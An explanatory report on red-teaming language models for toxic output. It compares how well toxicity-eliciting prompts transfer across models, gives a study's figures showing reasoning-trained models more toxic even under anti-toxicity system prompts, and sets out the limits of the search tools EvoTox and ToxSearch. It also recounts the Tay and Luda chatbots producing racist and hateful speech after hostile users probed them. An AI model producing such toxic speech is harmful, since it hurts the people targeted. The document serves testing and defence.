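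Some prompts transfer between models much better than others. The sentence about Trump's associates drew toxic text from Llama 3.1 8B in 27 of 100 runs but from OLMo-2 1B in 3 of 100, while a sentence about Hillary Clinton did so in 19 of 100 runs with each model. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model in their study, including those they had tried to make less toxic, to write at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. A prompt that works on many models is more useful for finding a common cause, such as text that appears in all their training data.

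### Causes outside the prompt

A result can stop applying even to the same model after further training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to follow instructions with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. The study used 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and three system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. The table gives the average expected toxicity for two of the system prompts.

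| Training | Neutral system prompt (%) | System prompt that forbids toxicity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Reasoning, by reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Reasoning, by imitating worked examples | 41.9 | 40.9 |

The models that had learned from worked examples were more than twice as toxic as the originals, and telling them to avoid toxicity hardly helped. Neither change involved the user's prompt. A search that used one version of a model under one system prompt would have missed both effects. EvoTox gives its target a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, and ToxSearch uses no system prompt. A company's customer service bot, by contrast, may have pages of instructions.

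Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that sent racist messages in 2016, failed in a setting that neither tool reproduces. It replied in public to other Twitter users, so hostile users could see which messages worked and build on them. Microsoft blamed an oversight about one kind of attack, without identifying the flaw the users exploited. Si and colleagues mention a similar case, the suspension of the South Korean chatbot Luda in 2021 over hateful speech and sexual discrimination.

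EvoTox sends every prompt in a new chat, so it can't find failures that build up over a conversation or depend on what other users have posted. A tester looking for such failures would have to run the search on the complete service, with its real instructions and sources of text, and repeat it whenever the company changes either.
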